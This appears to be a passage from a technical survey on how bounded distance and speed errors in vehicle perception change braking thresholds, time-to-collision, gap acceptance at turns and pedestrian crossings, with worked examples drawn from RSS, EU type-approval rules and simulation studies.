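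Some designs set the margin directly as a function of speed. *VLM-CASE* (2026) adds a margin of d₀ + τv to the RSS distance, multiplied by a factor that falls to zero when the view ahead is perfect. The fixed part d₀ works like an absolute bound, and τv suits an error caused by delay. Neither part matches a relative distance error, which requires a margin proportional to d_min, and d_min grows partly with the square of speed. With d₀ = 0, τ = 0.3 s and the factor at 1, the margin at 30 m/s is 9 m, exactly what a 10 per cent bound requires. At 40 m/s the margin is 12 m, but the bound requires 15.3 m.

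Only the bound on overestimates of the gap affects the braking threshold. If a sensor can read at most 1 m too long but up to 3 m too short, the threshold is still 91 m, although the car may then brake at a true gap of 94 m. Similarly, the monitor in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* uses lidar to check the positions of detected objects, but reliably detects only the errors that make an object seem farther away. The paper argues that errors in the other direction are typically not critical to safety, because a car that perceives an object as nearer than it is drives more cautiously.

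### When early braking is the greater danger

This argument is weaker for automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes hard at the last moment, so a needless stop can cause a rear-end collision. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) report in *Vision Zero* that manufacturers therefore tune AEB to react to very few false detections, which makes it miss more real dangers.

A system that must never brake needlessly has to assume the longest gap consistent with the sensor reading instead of the shortest. Suppose it should intervene only when braking at 8 m/s² would just avoid a stopped car. From 30 m/s, that takes 56.25 m, ignoring the response time. With a 1 m error bound, the system waits until the measured gap is 55.25 m. If the sensor reads 1 m too long, the true gap is 54.25 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 5.7 m/s. With a bound of 10 per cent of the true gap, the system waits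 for a reading of 50.6 m. The true gap may then be only 46 m, which gives an impact speed of 12.8 m/s. The system can therefore brake 10 m late under the same uncertainty that makes a car assuming the shortest gap brake 20 m early.

Nilsson, Fredriksson and Ödblom, in *Verification of Collision Avoidance Systems using Reachability Analysis*, analysed a system that avoids rear-end collisions by braking or steering. They computed the set of states from which a driver can certainly still avoid a collision, given limits on how hard both vehicles accelerate. They then enlarged the set by the largest possible distance error and checked whether the system could intervene anywhere inside it. In their example, they ruled out needless intervention over the whole set for errors of up to 0.25 m. Lidar trackers have larger vehicle position errors than this, although some parts of the set tolerate more.

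In the later paper *Worst Case Analysis of Automotive Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Nilsson, Ödblom and Fredriksson derived closed formulas for how early such a system may intervene in the worst case. They also identified scenarios where needless intervention cannot occur. Designers can use such formulas in reverse to find the sensor accuracy that a given threshold requires.

### Errors in speed

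When the lead car is moving, its speed also affects the required gap. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s and the lead car may brake at up to b_max = 8 m/s². The lead car then needs at least 56.25 m to stop. If the following car needs 90 m to stop, the required gap is 90 − 56.25 = 33.75 m.

If the following car overestimates the lead car's speed, it expects the lead car to travel farther while braking than it really will. A perceived speed v̂ with an absolute bound η could come from a true speed of v̂ − η. The extra gap needed is

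v̂²/(2b_max) − (v̂ − η)²/(2b_max) = η(2v̂ − η)/(2b_max).

For η = 1 m/s, the margin is 3.7 m at 30 m/s and 1.2 m at 10 m/s, so an absolute speed error produces a margin that grows almost in proportion to speed. For η = 3 m/s, the margin at 30 m/s is 10.7 m. When the reading is below η, the lead car may be standing still, and the margin is v̂²/(2b_max).

A relative bound has a stronger effect. If the error is at most a fraction κ of the perceived speed, replacing η with κv̂ gives a margin of

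κ(2 − κ)v̂²/(2b_max),

which grows with the square of speed. For κ = 10 per cent it is 1.2 m at 10 m/s and 10.7 m at 30 m/s, nine times as much. If the fraction refers to the true speed, the lowest possible speed is v̂/(1 + κ). *Safe Driving Capacity of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) expects a good perception system to be within 5 per cent of the truth, which on this reading adds 5.2 m at 30 m/s.

An error in the lead car's speed can lengthen the required gap only up to a limit. A following car that knows nothing about that speed must treat the lead car as stopped, which brings the required gap back to 90 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that assuming unlimited braking by the lead car has the same effect, and that traffic could not flow normally if every car made that assumption.

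The car's measurement of its own speed can also be wrong, and the dangerous error is an underestimate. The *Formal Verification* paper replaces the robot's measured speed everywhere in the safety condition with the highest speed consistent with the measurement, and proves that the robot then remains safe. In the car example, an error of 1 m/s at a reading of 30 m/s increases the response distance from 15 to 15.5 m and the braking distance from 75 to 80.1 m, a total of 5.6 m. The same error in the lead car's speed adds less, because it does not affect the response distance and because the lead car is assumed to brake harder.

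A speed error has a different effect on a machine that can change its speed almost at once. Mootz, Mojtahedi and Akhavian (2026), in *Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions*, tested a four-legged robot whose controller limits how fast it may approach an obstacle. This limit is a constant α times the robot's distance beyond a set minimum. The controller subtracts an error margin from the limit. The margin is the sum of the error bounds on the radar's Doppler speed and the robot's own speed, a term for the error in direction, and α times the distance error. Facing a stationary obstacle, the robot should stop at the minimum distance plus the margin divided by α. A distance error of 10 cm therefore moves the stopping point by 10 cm, and a speed error moves it by the error divided by α. The stopping point does not depend on the square of speed because the model does not include a braking distance.

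The predicted stopping distance was 0.758 m, and the robot stopped at 0.777 m on average. In 508 simulated encounters with moving obstacles, the robot entered the safety buffer twice when the controller used Doppler speed directly, and 15 or 25 times, depending on the tracker, when the controller estimated speed from successive distances. The comparison supports using Doppler for an obstacle that suddenly changes speed, but a car at 30 m/s must also allow for its braking distance.

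The braking rates in the formula can be uncertain too. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) considers a learned model that estimates the grip of the road under the lead car. Underestimating the grip is dangerous here because the lead car can stop sooner than expected. Suppose the model estimates a friction coefficient of 0.7 when the true value is 0.8, and friction alone limits the lead car's braking. From 30 m/s the lead car stops in 57.3 m instead of the expected 65.5 m, so the following car needs another 8.2 m of following distance.

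### Distance and speed errors together

To allow for all the errors at once, the car first computes d_min with the least favourable speeds, which are the highest possible for itself and the lowest possible for the lead car. It then applies the distance bound to the result. With a mixed distance bound, the threshold is

(1 + ε)·d_min(v̂ᵣ + ηᵣ, v̂_f − η_f) + δ,

where ηᵣ and η_f are the bounds on the two speeds. The order matters because a relative distance error also applies to the gap that the speed errors add.

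In the example with both cars at 30 m/s, an error of 1 m/s in the lead car's speed raises d_min from 33.75 to 37.4 m. Adding an equal error in the car's own speed raises it to 43.0 m. A 10 per cent distance error then brings the braking threshold to 47.3 m, and an additional absolute distance error of 1 m brings it to 48.3 m.

If every error goes the other way, the car brakes much earlier than necessary. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, but the car reads its own speed as 31 m/s and the lead car's as 29 m/s. To allow for error, it assumes speeds of 32 and 28 m/s, which gives a d_min of 52.3 m and a threshold of 58.6 m. If the distance reading is also as short as the bound permits, the true gap is 66.2 m when the reading reaches that threshold, almost twice the 33.75 m the car needs.

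The worst case combines errors that may never occur together. Groß and colleagues describe a related problem in systems that give each uncertain quantity a fixed share of the acceptable uncertainty. When one quantity slightly exceeds its share while another does not use its own, the system falls back on a needlessly pessimistic value. They suggest combining the uncertainties first, then choosing the margin for the resulting safe distance. For bounded errors, the equivalent is to bound the combinations of distance and speed error that the sensor can produce, instead of bounding each error separately.

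### Repeated readings without a margin

A car takes many readings as it approaches an obstacle, but whether they let it correct an initial error without a margin depends on how the error varies between readings.

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) studies a car that brakes as soon as a distance estimate falls below a threshold. The buffer is the difference between that threshold and the braking distance. With a 9 m buffer, a car at 30 m/s that receives ten readings a second gets three readings before the buffer runs out. If their errors are independent, one accurate reading among the three may be enough for the car to brake in time, but a bias affects all three. With a 1 m buffer, the car may get no reading within it, because it travels 3 m between readings. The response time must therefore include the interval between readings, which the error bound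 does not cover.

Once braking has begun, the car can use each reading to adjust how hard it brakes. Suppose it is travelling at 30 m/s, 90 m from the stopped car, and its brakes respond at once. Suppose also that it continuously brakes at v²/(2d̂), the constant rate that would stop it within the perceived distance d̂. With accurate readings, it brakes at 5 m/s² throughout and stops just as it reaches the stopped car.

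Now let the sensor always read 1 m too long. The car starts to brake for a stop after 91 m, at 4.95 m/s². Every later reading is consistent with that plan, because the error never changes, so the braking rate stays the same and the car hits the obstacle after 90 m. Its speed at distance d is

v = v₀√((d + δ)/(d₀ + δ)),

where v₀ and d₀ are its initial speed and distance. At d = 0 this gives 30/√91 = 3.1 m/s, or about 11 km/h. Since the impact speed grows with the square root of the error, even a constant 10 cm overestimate leads to a collision at 1 m/s.

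A constant 10 per cent overestimate behaves differently because the error shrinks as the car approaches. At 90 m the car perceives 99 m and brakes at 4.5 m/s², which is too gentle. At 10 m it perceives 11 m, so the error is only 1 m, but the car is travelling faster than it should be and has to brake harder. Solving dv/dd = v/(2(1 + ε)d) gives a speed of

v = v₀(d/d₀)^(1/(2(1 + ε))),

and a braking rate of

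v₀²/(2(1 + ε)d₀) × (d₀/d)^(ε/(1 + ε)).

| True distance left | Speed, accurate readings | Speed, 1 m overestimate | Speed, 10% overestimate | Braking, 10% overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 4.5 m/s² |
| 45 m | 21.2 m/s | 21.3 m/s | 21.9 m/s | 4.8 m/s² |
| 10 m | 10.0 m/s | 10.4 m/s | 11.1 m/s | 5.6 m/s² |
| 1 m | 3.2 m/s | 4.4 m/s | 3.9 m/s | 6.8 m/s² |
| 0 m | 0 | 3.1 m/s | 0 | No finite limit |

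The car with the relative error stops only if its brakes can deliver the ever harder braking that the formula requires over the last few centimetres. If they can deliver no more than 6 m/s², they reach that limit 4.2 m from the obstacle, and the car hits it at 2.3 m/s. A relative error can therefore also cause a collision, but the impact is slower than with the constant error of 1 m, even though the relative error is 9 m at the start.

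Aiming to stop short of the obstacle solves both problems at these speeds. *The missing link* (2021), a safety case for a perception component, assumes a policy of stopping comfortably 4 m behind a stationary vehicle. Under that policy, a car whose sensor always overestimates the distance by 1 m stops 3 m away. With a 10 per cent overestimate it would stop 3.6 m away, or 3.0 m if its brakes are limited to 6 m/s². The braking threshold still needs its own margin, because a car that starts to brake too late may need more than 6 m/s² from the outset.

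With emergency braking of 8 m/s², the car with the constant 1 m error can still avoid the collision until it is 1.6 m from the obstacle. This figure comes from applying the test in *The missing link*, which treats an interruption in braking as hazardous once the remaining distance is shorter than v²/(2a), where a is the strongest emergency braking available. An accurate short-range sensor could therefore prevent the collision if it corrected the distance, and the brakes responded, before that point.

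If the errors fluctuate, later readings partly correct earlier ones, but a system that acts on a single reading may brake too early. Stellet (2016), in *Statistical modelling of algorithms for signal processing in systems based on environment perception*, simulated sequences of up to 50 random values and calculated the chance that at least one would be more than one standard deviation above the mean. With 50 independent values, this happens almost every time. If the values are perfectly correlated, the chance is only 16 per cent, the same as for a single value. Stellet notes that tracking makes successive errors correlated, because each estimate reuses earlier measurements. A calculation that treats the readings as independent therefore overestimates both how often fluctuations trigger early braking and how reliably later readings correct an error that would delay braking.

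### Time-to-collision and scale errors

Many emergency braking systems use time-to-collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In the running example it is 90/30 = 3 s. According to *Vision Zero*, these systems typically activate when TTC falls to between 1 and 2 s.

A constant scale error cancels in time to collision (TTC) if the same sensor provides both the distance and the closing speed, because both are then wrong by the same percentage. With a 10 per cent overestimate, the perceived TTC is (1.1 × 90 m)/(1.1 × 30 m/s) = 3 s, which is the true value. A single camera can provide TTC without a distance measurement. The width of the vehicle ahead in the image is fW/d, where f is the camera's focal length, W is the vehicle's real width and d is its distance. Dividing this image width by the rate at which it grows gives d divided by the closing speed, so the unknown W cancels.

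With a focal length of 740 pixels, a car 1.82 m wide appears 14.96 pixels wide at 90 m. After 0.1 s at 30 m/s it is 87 m away and appears 15.48 pixels wide. Dividing the first width by the growth of 0.516 pixels and multiplying by 0.1 s gives 2.9 s, the correct time to collision (TTC) at 87 m. If the camera overestimates the growth by a quarter of a pixel, however, the calculated TTC is 2.0 s. This method removes the scale error but not the pixel error, and the camera needs a longer interval to reduce the pixel error's effect.

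A constant offset in the measured distance carries over into the perceived time to collision (TTC). A reading one metre too long makes the TTC too long by 1 m divided by the closing speed, which is 0.03 s at 30 m/s and 1 s at 1 m/s.

Stopping distance depends on the braking rate, which does not change with the camera's scale. If the camera overestimates both the gap and the closing speed by 10 per cent, the calculated braking distance grows by 21 per cent because it depends on the square of speed. For the stopped car, the perceived speed of 33 m/s gives a stopping distance of 16.5 + 90.75 = 107.25 m. The perceived gap falls to that value when the true gap is 97.5 m, so the car brakes 7.5 m early. If it takes its speed from accurate wheel sensors instead, it brakes at 90/1.1 = 81.8 m, which is 8.2 m late.

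The two cases reverse when the camera underestimates the distance. If it places a vehicle 10 per cent too near, it also underestimates the closing speed by 10 per cent. A car that uses this speed brakes too late, at 82.5 m, while a car that uses its wheel sensors brakes too early, at 100 m. Whether overestimating the distance is dangerous therefore depends on where the speed comes from. A threshold that applies the distance bound but treats the speed as exact protects the car with wheel sensors, but not the one that relies on the camera's speed.

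The braking rate needed to avoid the stopped car, v²/(2d), shows the same effect. Stellet's sensitivity formulas imply that a 1 per cent error in distance changes this rate by about 1 per cent, and a 1 per cent error in closing speed changes it by about 2 per cent. When the measured distance and closing speed are both 10 per cent too high, so is the calculated braking rate.

TTC avoids the scale error only because it ignores how hard the cars can brake, so it is a poor substitute for a safe distance. With a threshold of 2 s, the car at 30 m/s starts to respond 60 m from the stopped car, although braking alone takes 75 m. After the 0.5 s response it has 45 m left, and it hits the obstacle at 19 m/s. When the speeds are almost equal, TTC gives hardly any warning. *Vision Zero* gives the example of a car at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s, where a system with a 2 s threshold does not react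 until the gap is 2 cm. With the braking rates used above, a car that allows for sudden braking by the lead car needs a gap of about 7.1 m.

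## How does an error bound change a decision to yield?

A car waiting to turn across oncoming traffic must decide when to go, a decision traffic engineers call gap acceptance. Suppose an oncoming vehicle is s metres from the conflict area, the patch of road that both paths cross, and approaches at speed u. It arrives after s/u seconds. If the waiting car needs t seconds to clear the area, it may go when s/u is at least t.

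In this example, the car takes 1 s to start moving, then accelerates at 1.6 m/s² and covers 20 m in the next 5 s, so its clearing time is 6 s. An oncoming vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h) covers 90 m in that time, which is therefore the shortest acceptable gap. Human drivers make similar choices. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites a Californian study of 1,573 left turns in which half of the accepted gaps were shorter than 6 s and 15 per cent were shorter than 4.1 s.

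### Distance error and speed error

The dangerous case is a vehicle that is nearer and faster than it seems. With absolute bounds, a vehicle perceived at distance ŝ and speed û may really be at ŝ − δ and moving at û + η. The car may go only if this vehicle would still arrive too late to hit it:

ŝ ≥ t(û + η) + δ.

With error bounds of δ = 2 m on distance and η = 1 m/s on speed, and a perceived speed of 15 m/s, the required gap rises from 90 to 98 m. The speed error adds 6 m and the distance error adds 2 m, because the 6 s clearing time multiplies η but not δ. For a lorry that needs 12 s to clear the area, the same speed error would add 12 m and the distance error still only 2 m.

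Over 6 s, the typical speed error of the lidar tracker on the French motorway adds 2.3 m to the error in a vehicle's predicted position, compared with a position error of 0.83 m. A radar's Doppler error of 0.1 m/s adds only 0.6 m over the same time. When a tracker infers a new vehicle's speed from two successive readings, the error can reach 4 m/s, which adds 24 m.

With relative bounds, the true distance may be as short as ŝ/(1 + ε) and the true speed as high as û/(1 − κ). The condition becomes

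ŝ/û ≥ t(1 + ε)/(1 − κ).

For ε = 10 per cent and κ = 5 per cent, the required time gap rises from 6 s to 6.95 s, which is 104 m at 15 m/s. The distance error contributes more here only because its bound is twice as large. A 5 per cent error would have almost the same effect on either measurement, adding 4.5 m for distance and 4.7 m for speed.

The relative formula assumes that the measured distance is too long and the measured speed too low. But when a single camera assumes every vehicle has the same width, the resulting scale error changes both by the same factor and cancels in ŝ/û, as it does in time-to-collision. A designer who enters 30 per cent for both bounds gets a required gap of 11.1 s, although this error alone would leave the arrival time correct.

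Both formulas also assume that the oncoming vehicle keeps its speed. If it accelerates at 1 m/s² for 6 s, it travels 18 m farther than expected, which is more than either perception margin covers.

### A decision that is hard to reverse

A car following another can correct an early mistake by braking harder, but a turning car has only a short time to abandon the turn, because braking halfway through may stop it in the path of the vehicle it should have yielded to.

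Suppose the car waits 4 m short of the conflict area. If it decides to stop after setting off, it keeps accelerating for 0.5 s before braking at 6 m/s². It can stop short of the area only if it makes that decision within 1.5 s of starting to move. At the end of those 1.5 s, the oncoming vehicle is 37.5 m nearer than when the car decided to go, so new readings may already have made the error detectable.

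If the car makes the decision 0.5 s later, it stops with its front 2.3 m inside the conflict area. Accelerating may be better at that point. If the car immediately increases its acceleration from 1.6 to 3 m/s², it clears the area about 0.55 s sooner. The oncoming vehicle travels 8 m in that time, so the harder acceleration makes up for an error about as large as the 8 m margin in the first example, but not for a much larger one.

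*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) examines when it is safe for a car turning right across the path of an oncoming vehicle to stop as quickly as possible. It proposes a catalogue of responses, each with a condition under which it is safe, and the car chooses one whose condition is true. The catalogue could include accelerating out of the intersection. With an error bound, the condition must be true for every state that fits the readings, so there may be positions where neither stopping nor accelerating meets its condition.

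*Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) describes a car that has begun an unprotected left turn while other vehicles hide the oncoming traffic. The car cannot guarantee its safety whether it yields or continues. It also cannot edge forward for a better view, because most jurisdictions forbid drivers to enter an intersection unless they are sure they can clear it.

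In June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was hit while turning left in San Francisco. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), which Cruise filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, an oncoming vehicle was travelling at about 40 mph in a right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit. The Cruise car predicted that the vehicle would turn right into its path and braked hard, but the vehicle went straight and hit the rear of the Cruise car. Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type. The car mispredicted the other vehicle's path, so a bound on distance or speed error would not have covered the mistake. But stopping during the turn left the car exposed to oncoming traffic, as misjudging a gap would.

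### Vehicles far away

A yielding car also has to measure vehicles much farther away. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 15 m/s needs 26 m to stop behind a stationary vehicle. To turn across traffic moving at 15 m/s, a car must judge a vehicle 90 m away.

For the single camera described earlier, a one-pixel error can add up to 0.8 m to the reading at 26 m and up to 10 m at 90 m. If oncoming traffic moves at 25 m/s, the required gap is 150 m, and a one-pixel error can make a vehicle at that distance appear to be 180 m away. The car would have to wait for a reading of 180 m, and oncoming traffic takes 1.2 s to cover the extra 30 m.

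At these distances the system may also fail to detect the vehicle. *Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions* (2025) simulates two collisions of this kind. In one, a car at 50 km/h can detect vehicles only within 10 m and drives into the path of crossing traffic. In the other, the car can detect vehicles within 50 m, but one approaches at 200 km/h and reaches the crossing point 0.9 s after detection.

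A car that sees no vehicle within R metres may go if any vehicle beyond R would take at least the clearing time, t seconds, to arrive. R must therefore be at least t times the highest speed the car expects of other vehicles. With a clearing time of 6 s, a 50 m view is long enough only if other vehicles travel no faster than 8.3 m/s (30 km/h). Fog that cuts a lidar's range to 18 m would make the turn unsafe if anything could approach faster than 3 m/s.

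### The RSS right-of-way rule

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a less demanding standard for crossing routes. They consider the distance between two vehicles safe if at least one of these conditions is true:

- The vehicle without priority can still stop before it enters the other's route.
- One vehicle is nearer the crossing, and if it brakes hard, the other can still stop behind it.
- The times at which the two vehicles could reach any shared point do not overlap.

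A car may turn in front of a vehicle with right of way and make it slow down, provided that vehicle can stop in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this essential in dense traffic. They also state that right of way "is given, not taken", so a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the intersection if there is enough distance.

The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles start from the stricter principle that crossing traffic with priority should not have to slow down. Where traffic density justifies an exception, the priority vehicle's time to the crossing point must stay above a threshold. The threshold depends on that vehicle's speed, a reaction time of 1.5 s and a deceleration of at most 3 m/s². At 15 m/s, these values give a stopping distance of 60 m, which the vehicle would cover in 4 s at constant speed.

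The table compares the gap required under each standard for a vehicle perceived at 15 m/s. The last row uses the sample RSS values from the first section, which include a response time of 0.3 s, too short for a human driver.

| Standard | Gap with exact readings | Gap with δ = 2 m and η = 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| The car clears the area before the other arrives | 90 m | 98 m |
| The other can stop: 1.5 s reaction, braking at 3 m/s² | 60 m | 68.7 m |
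| The other can stop: sample RSS values | 35.0 m | 41.3 m |

The bounds add a similar number of metres in each row, so they lengthen the gap by a larger percentage where the standard is looser, by 9 per cent in the first row and 18 per cent in the last.

The third RSS condition needs an interval of possible arrival times for each vehicle. It covers every time at which the vehicle could reach the shared point if it accelerates or brakes within set limits during the response time and then brakes. A vehicle that would stop short has no arrival time. With the sample values, a vehicle measured at 36 m away and 15 m/s stops after 35.0 m, short of the crossing. But with the error bounds above, it may really be 34 m away and moving at 16 m/s. It would then reach the crossing after 2.8 s, still travelling at 6.5 m/s.

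To widen an interval for error, the car calculates the other vehicle's earliest arrival from the shortest distance and highest speed that fit the readings, and its latest exit from the longest distance and lowest speed. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vehicle keeps a constant speed. It appears to be 98 m away and moving at 15 m/s, and it must travel 10 m through the conflict area before its rear is clear. Based on the readings alone, it will be in the area from 6.5 to 7.2 s from now. With the error bounds, it may be there at any time from 6.0 to 7.9 s.

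Unlike the braking threshold, a turn between two vehicles depends on errors in both directions. If the first vehicle is measured at 30 m away and the second at 130 m, both travelling at 15 m/s, the measured free window is 6.0 s. The first may leave later than measured and the second may arrive earlier, so only 5.0 s are certain to be free.

*Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019) uses a similar test. Its method predicts when each vehicle will enter and leave the intersection, adds safety margins, and lets a vehicle go only if the intervals do not overlap. Its uncertainty constant of 0.25 accounts for vehicles departing from the expected speed pattern, not for sensor error.

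### A pedestrian at a crossing

Whether a pedestrian's path meets a car's depends on the pedestrian's position and speed across the road. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is 30 m from a crossing, 3 s away. A pedestrian 4 m to the side of the car's path is walking towards that path at 1.4 m/s and will reach it in 2.9 s. A 1 m error in the car's distance to the crossing changes its arrival time by only 0.1 s. But if the pedestrian's sideways position could be off by up to 0.5 m and their speed by up to 0.3 m/s, they may step into the car's path at any time from 2.1 to 4.1 s.

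The car can safely pass first only if the pedestrian is far enough away. A car 5 m long needs 3.5 s to get past, and the pedestrian covers 4.9 m in that time. With the error bounds, the perceived sideways distance must be at least 3.5 s × 1.7 m/s + 0.5 m, or about 6.5 m. This is the same formula as for the oncoming vehicle, and the speed error again adds more than the position error.

A camera measures the speed of a crossing pedestrian better than that of an oncoming car. At 30 m, a one-pixel error shifts the pedestrian's measured position by 4 cm sideways but by 1 m along the line of sight. Two readings with that error, taken half a second apart, give the sideways speed to within 0.16 m/s if the software follows the same point on the moving body and corrects for the car's own rotation. Doppler radar helps little because the pedestrian moves almost entirely across its line of sight.

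RSS requires a car to be able to stay outside the area a pedestrian could reach. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a delay of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², so someone standing in a residential street could reach 0.5 m. If the speed reading can be wrong by 0.5 m/s, that distance roughly doubles to 1.06 m. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, the same values give about 5 m, although they state roughly 15 m.

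Under the EU rules, an automated car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If the car can underestimate a pedestrian's sideways speed by 0.3 m/s, it must be ready to avoid one who appears to be walking at 3.9 km/h but is really walking at 5 km/h.

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested such errors in simulation by adding them to the true positions given to Apollo, an open-source driving system. They ran each test at least 30 times. When a pedestrian crossed the road, random errors with a standard deviation of up to 12 per cent in distance and 1.5° in direction hardly changed the car's clearance. However, these errors varied independently from image to image, so a tracker could smooth them out, unlike a constant bias.

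In another test, the reported positions were perfect, but the system often lost track of the pedestrian and treated the next detection as a new person. When this happened about half the time, the system could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict that the car and pedestrian would cross paths and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this to the fatal collision between an experimental automated car and a pedestrian in March 2018.

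### The cost in waiting time

A driver who demands a longer gap waits longer for one. Suppose vehicles arrive at random at an average rate of q per second, and the waiting car needs a gap of T seconds. A gap is long enough with probability e^(−qT), so the car rejects e^(qT) − 1 gaps on average. Multiplying this by the average length of a rejected gap gives a mean wait of

(e^(qT) − 1 − qT)/q.

At q = 0.2, or one vehicle every 5 s on average, a car that needs a 6 s gap accepts 30 per cent of gaps, and its mean wait is 5.6 s. If the relative bounds raise the required gap by 16 per cent, to 6.95 s, the car accepts 25 per cent of gaps and its mean wait rises by 45 per cent, to 8.1 s.

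| Traffic | Mean wait, exact readings (6 s) | Absolute bounds (6.53 s) | Relative bounds (6.95 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle every 10 s | 2.2 s | 2.7 s | 3.1 s |
| One vehicle every 5 s | 5.6 s | 6.9 s | 8.1 s |
| One vehicle every 2.5 s | 19.1 s | 25.1 s | 30.8 s |

The waiting time that a bound adds therefore depends strongly on traffic. The relative bounds add less than a second in the lightest traffic in the table and nearly 12 s in the heaviest. If a designer enters a 30 per cent bound for both distance and speed, the car requires a gap of 11.1 s, and its mean wait is 30 s with one vehicle every 5 s. Nearly 25 s of that wait comes from guarding against a camera error that cancels out.

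These waits assume accurate readings. If the sensor reads distance 10 per cent short and speed 5 per cent fast, a requirement of 6.95 s excludes true gaps shorter than 8.1 s, and the mean wait rises to 12.2 s. Real traffic is also less random than the formula assumes. Traffic lights bunch vehicles and leave longer gaps between the groups, which usually shortens the wait.

### Simulated errors at an intersection

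Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated 18,356 crossings of an intersection without traffic lights. Five vehicles with priority approached along a one-way street at up to 54 km/h. The automated car predicted when the intersection would be free, chose one of those periods and adjusted its speed to arrive in the middle of it. It collided in a little over 1 per cent of the 8,695 runs with only ordinary sensor noise. In the other 9,661 runs, the team could add one of six errors, with a probability between 1 and 50 per cent.

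| Added error | Odds of a collision compared with ordinary noise |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Blind region 40° to 60° wide | 4.9 times |
| All vehicles rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.5 times |
| Ghost vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Delay of 0.29 or 0.58 s | 1.8 times |
| Distances wrong by up to 100 per cent | 1.5 times, not statistically significant |

The delay results suggest how large an error this controller could tolerate. A delay of 0.29 s, in which a vehicle at 54 km/h travels 4.4 m, did not significantly change the odds of a collision, but a delay of 0.58 s, or 8.7 m, tripled them. Rotating the perceived vehicles 25° to the right raised the odds about sevenfold, while no leftward rotation had a significant effect.

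The weak effect of distance errors is surprising, since an error of 100 per cent can make a vehicle seem twice as far away as it is. One possible reason is that each run applied the same percentage to every vehicle throughout. The controller received the vehicles' positions, and if it calculated their speeds from these, the error would cancel out in the arrival times. The evidence is also thin, because the published odds imply only about nine collisions in the roughly 500 runs allotted to distance errors. In half of these runs, the team decided once, at the start, whether to add the error, so only about 45 runs in that half included it.

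Nascimento and colleagues also report that added errors cut the average minimum distance to the nearest vehicle from 8.62 to 7.02 m, but some other difference between the two sets of runs must have contributed. In the runs with a single draw at the start, the average fell by 1.73 m, although only about 18 per cent of those runs should have contained an error. To produce that fall, the affected runs would have needed an average reduction of 9.5 m, which is more than the original distance. The collision odds are therefore the more reliable result.

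Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, used a probabilistic model built from recorded human driving at up to 80 km/h to compare missed hazards at intersections with those on the roads between them. If the system initially overlooked one hazard in 1,000, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours of driving was about 0.1 per cent. Above 15 m/s, hazards overlooked between intersections contributed more to the risk than those at intersections, and the reverse was true at lower speeds. The model includes only hazards that require the car to brake, so it does not cover a waiting car that pulls out into too short a gap.

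## Which errors change the decision, and which do not?

The size of a sensor error alone is a poor guide to whether it matters. The car in the earlier braking example needs 90 m to stop from 30 m/s behind a stationary vehicle. If its sensor reads 165 m when the true gap is 150 m, the 15 m error is harmless because the car would also drive on with a perfect sensor. If the sensor reads 92 m when the true gap is 88 m, the 4 m error is dangerous because the car drives on when it can no longer stop in time.

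### A 5 m error at 150 m

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a 10 per cent error bound, or 15 m at 150 m, feasible at long range, but they show that a much smaller error can be unacceptable. If a car driving at 30 m/s has a stationary vehicle 150 m ahead in its lane and cannot change lanes, it must start braking now at 30²/(2 × 150) = 3 m/s². If the vehicle is on the roadside instead, the car doesn't need to brake hard. The two positions are 5 m apart, so confusing them is an error of only 3.3 per cent of the distance.

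A sensor's measurement of direction would have to be wrong by 1.9° to shift a vehicle's measured position 5 m sideways at 150 m, and the long-range radar described earlier is accurate to 0.1°. On a bend, however, an error in distance alone can place a vehicle outside its lane. Suppose the road curves with a radius of 500 m and a vehicle is in the middle of the lane, 150 m ahead along the road. A camera that measures the direction correctly but overestimates the distance by 10 per cent places the vehicle 2.5 m from the centre of the lane, towards the outside of the bend. If the lane is 3.5 m wide, that position is 0.75 m beyond its edge.

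### Position measured in lanes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues solve the problem by describing each object's position relative to the lane. The software represents the centre of the lane as a curve, with a lane width at every point, and finds the point on the curve nearest to the object. The distance along the curve to that point is the object's longitudinal position, p_lon. The distance from that point to the object, divided by the lane width, is its lateral position, p_lat. The error is the larger of

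|p̂_lat − p_lat| and |p̂_lon − p_lon| / max{p_lon, 1}.

The sideways error therefore has an absolute bound, measured in lane widths. The error along the lane has a relative bound, and its denominator has the one-metre minimum explained in the first section.

With a lane width of 3.5 m and an object 150 m away, a 5 m sideways error that mistakes the roadside for the lane now counts as 5/3.5 = 1.43, while a 5 m error along the lane still counts as 5/150 = 0.033. A limit of 0.1 allows an error of 15 m along the lane but only 35 cm sideways. The published definition should give the lateral position a sign, because it currently measures only the distance. Without a sign, a vehicle one lane to the left that the system places one lane to the right would have no lateral error.

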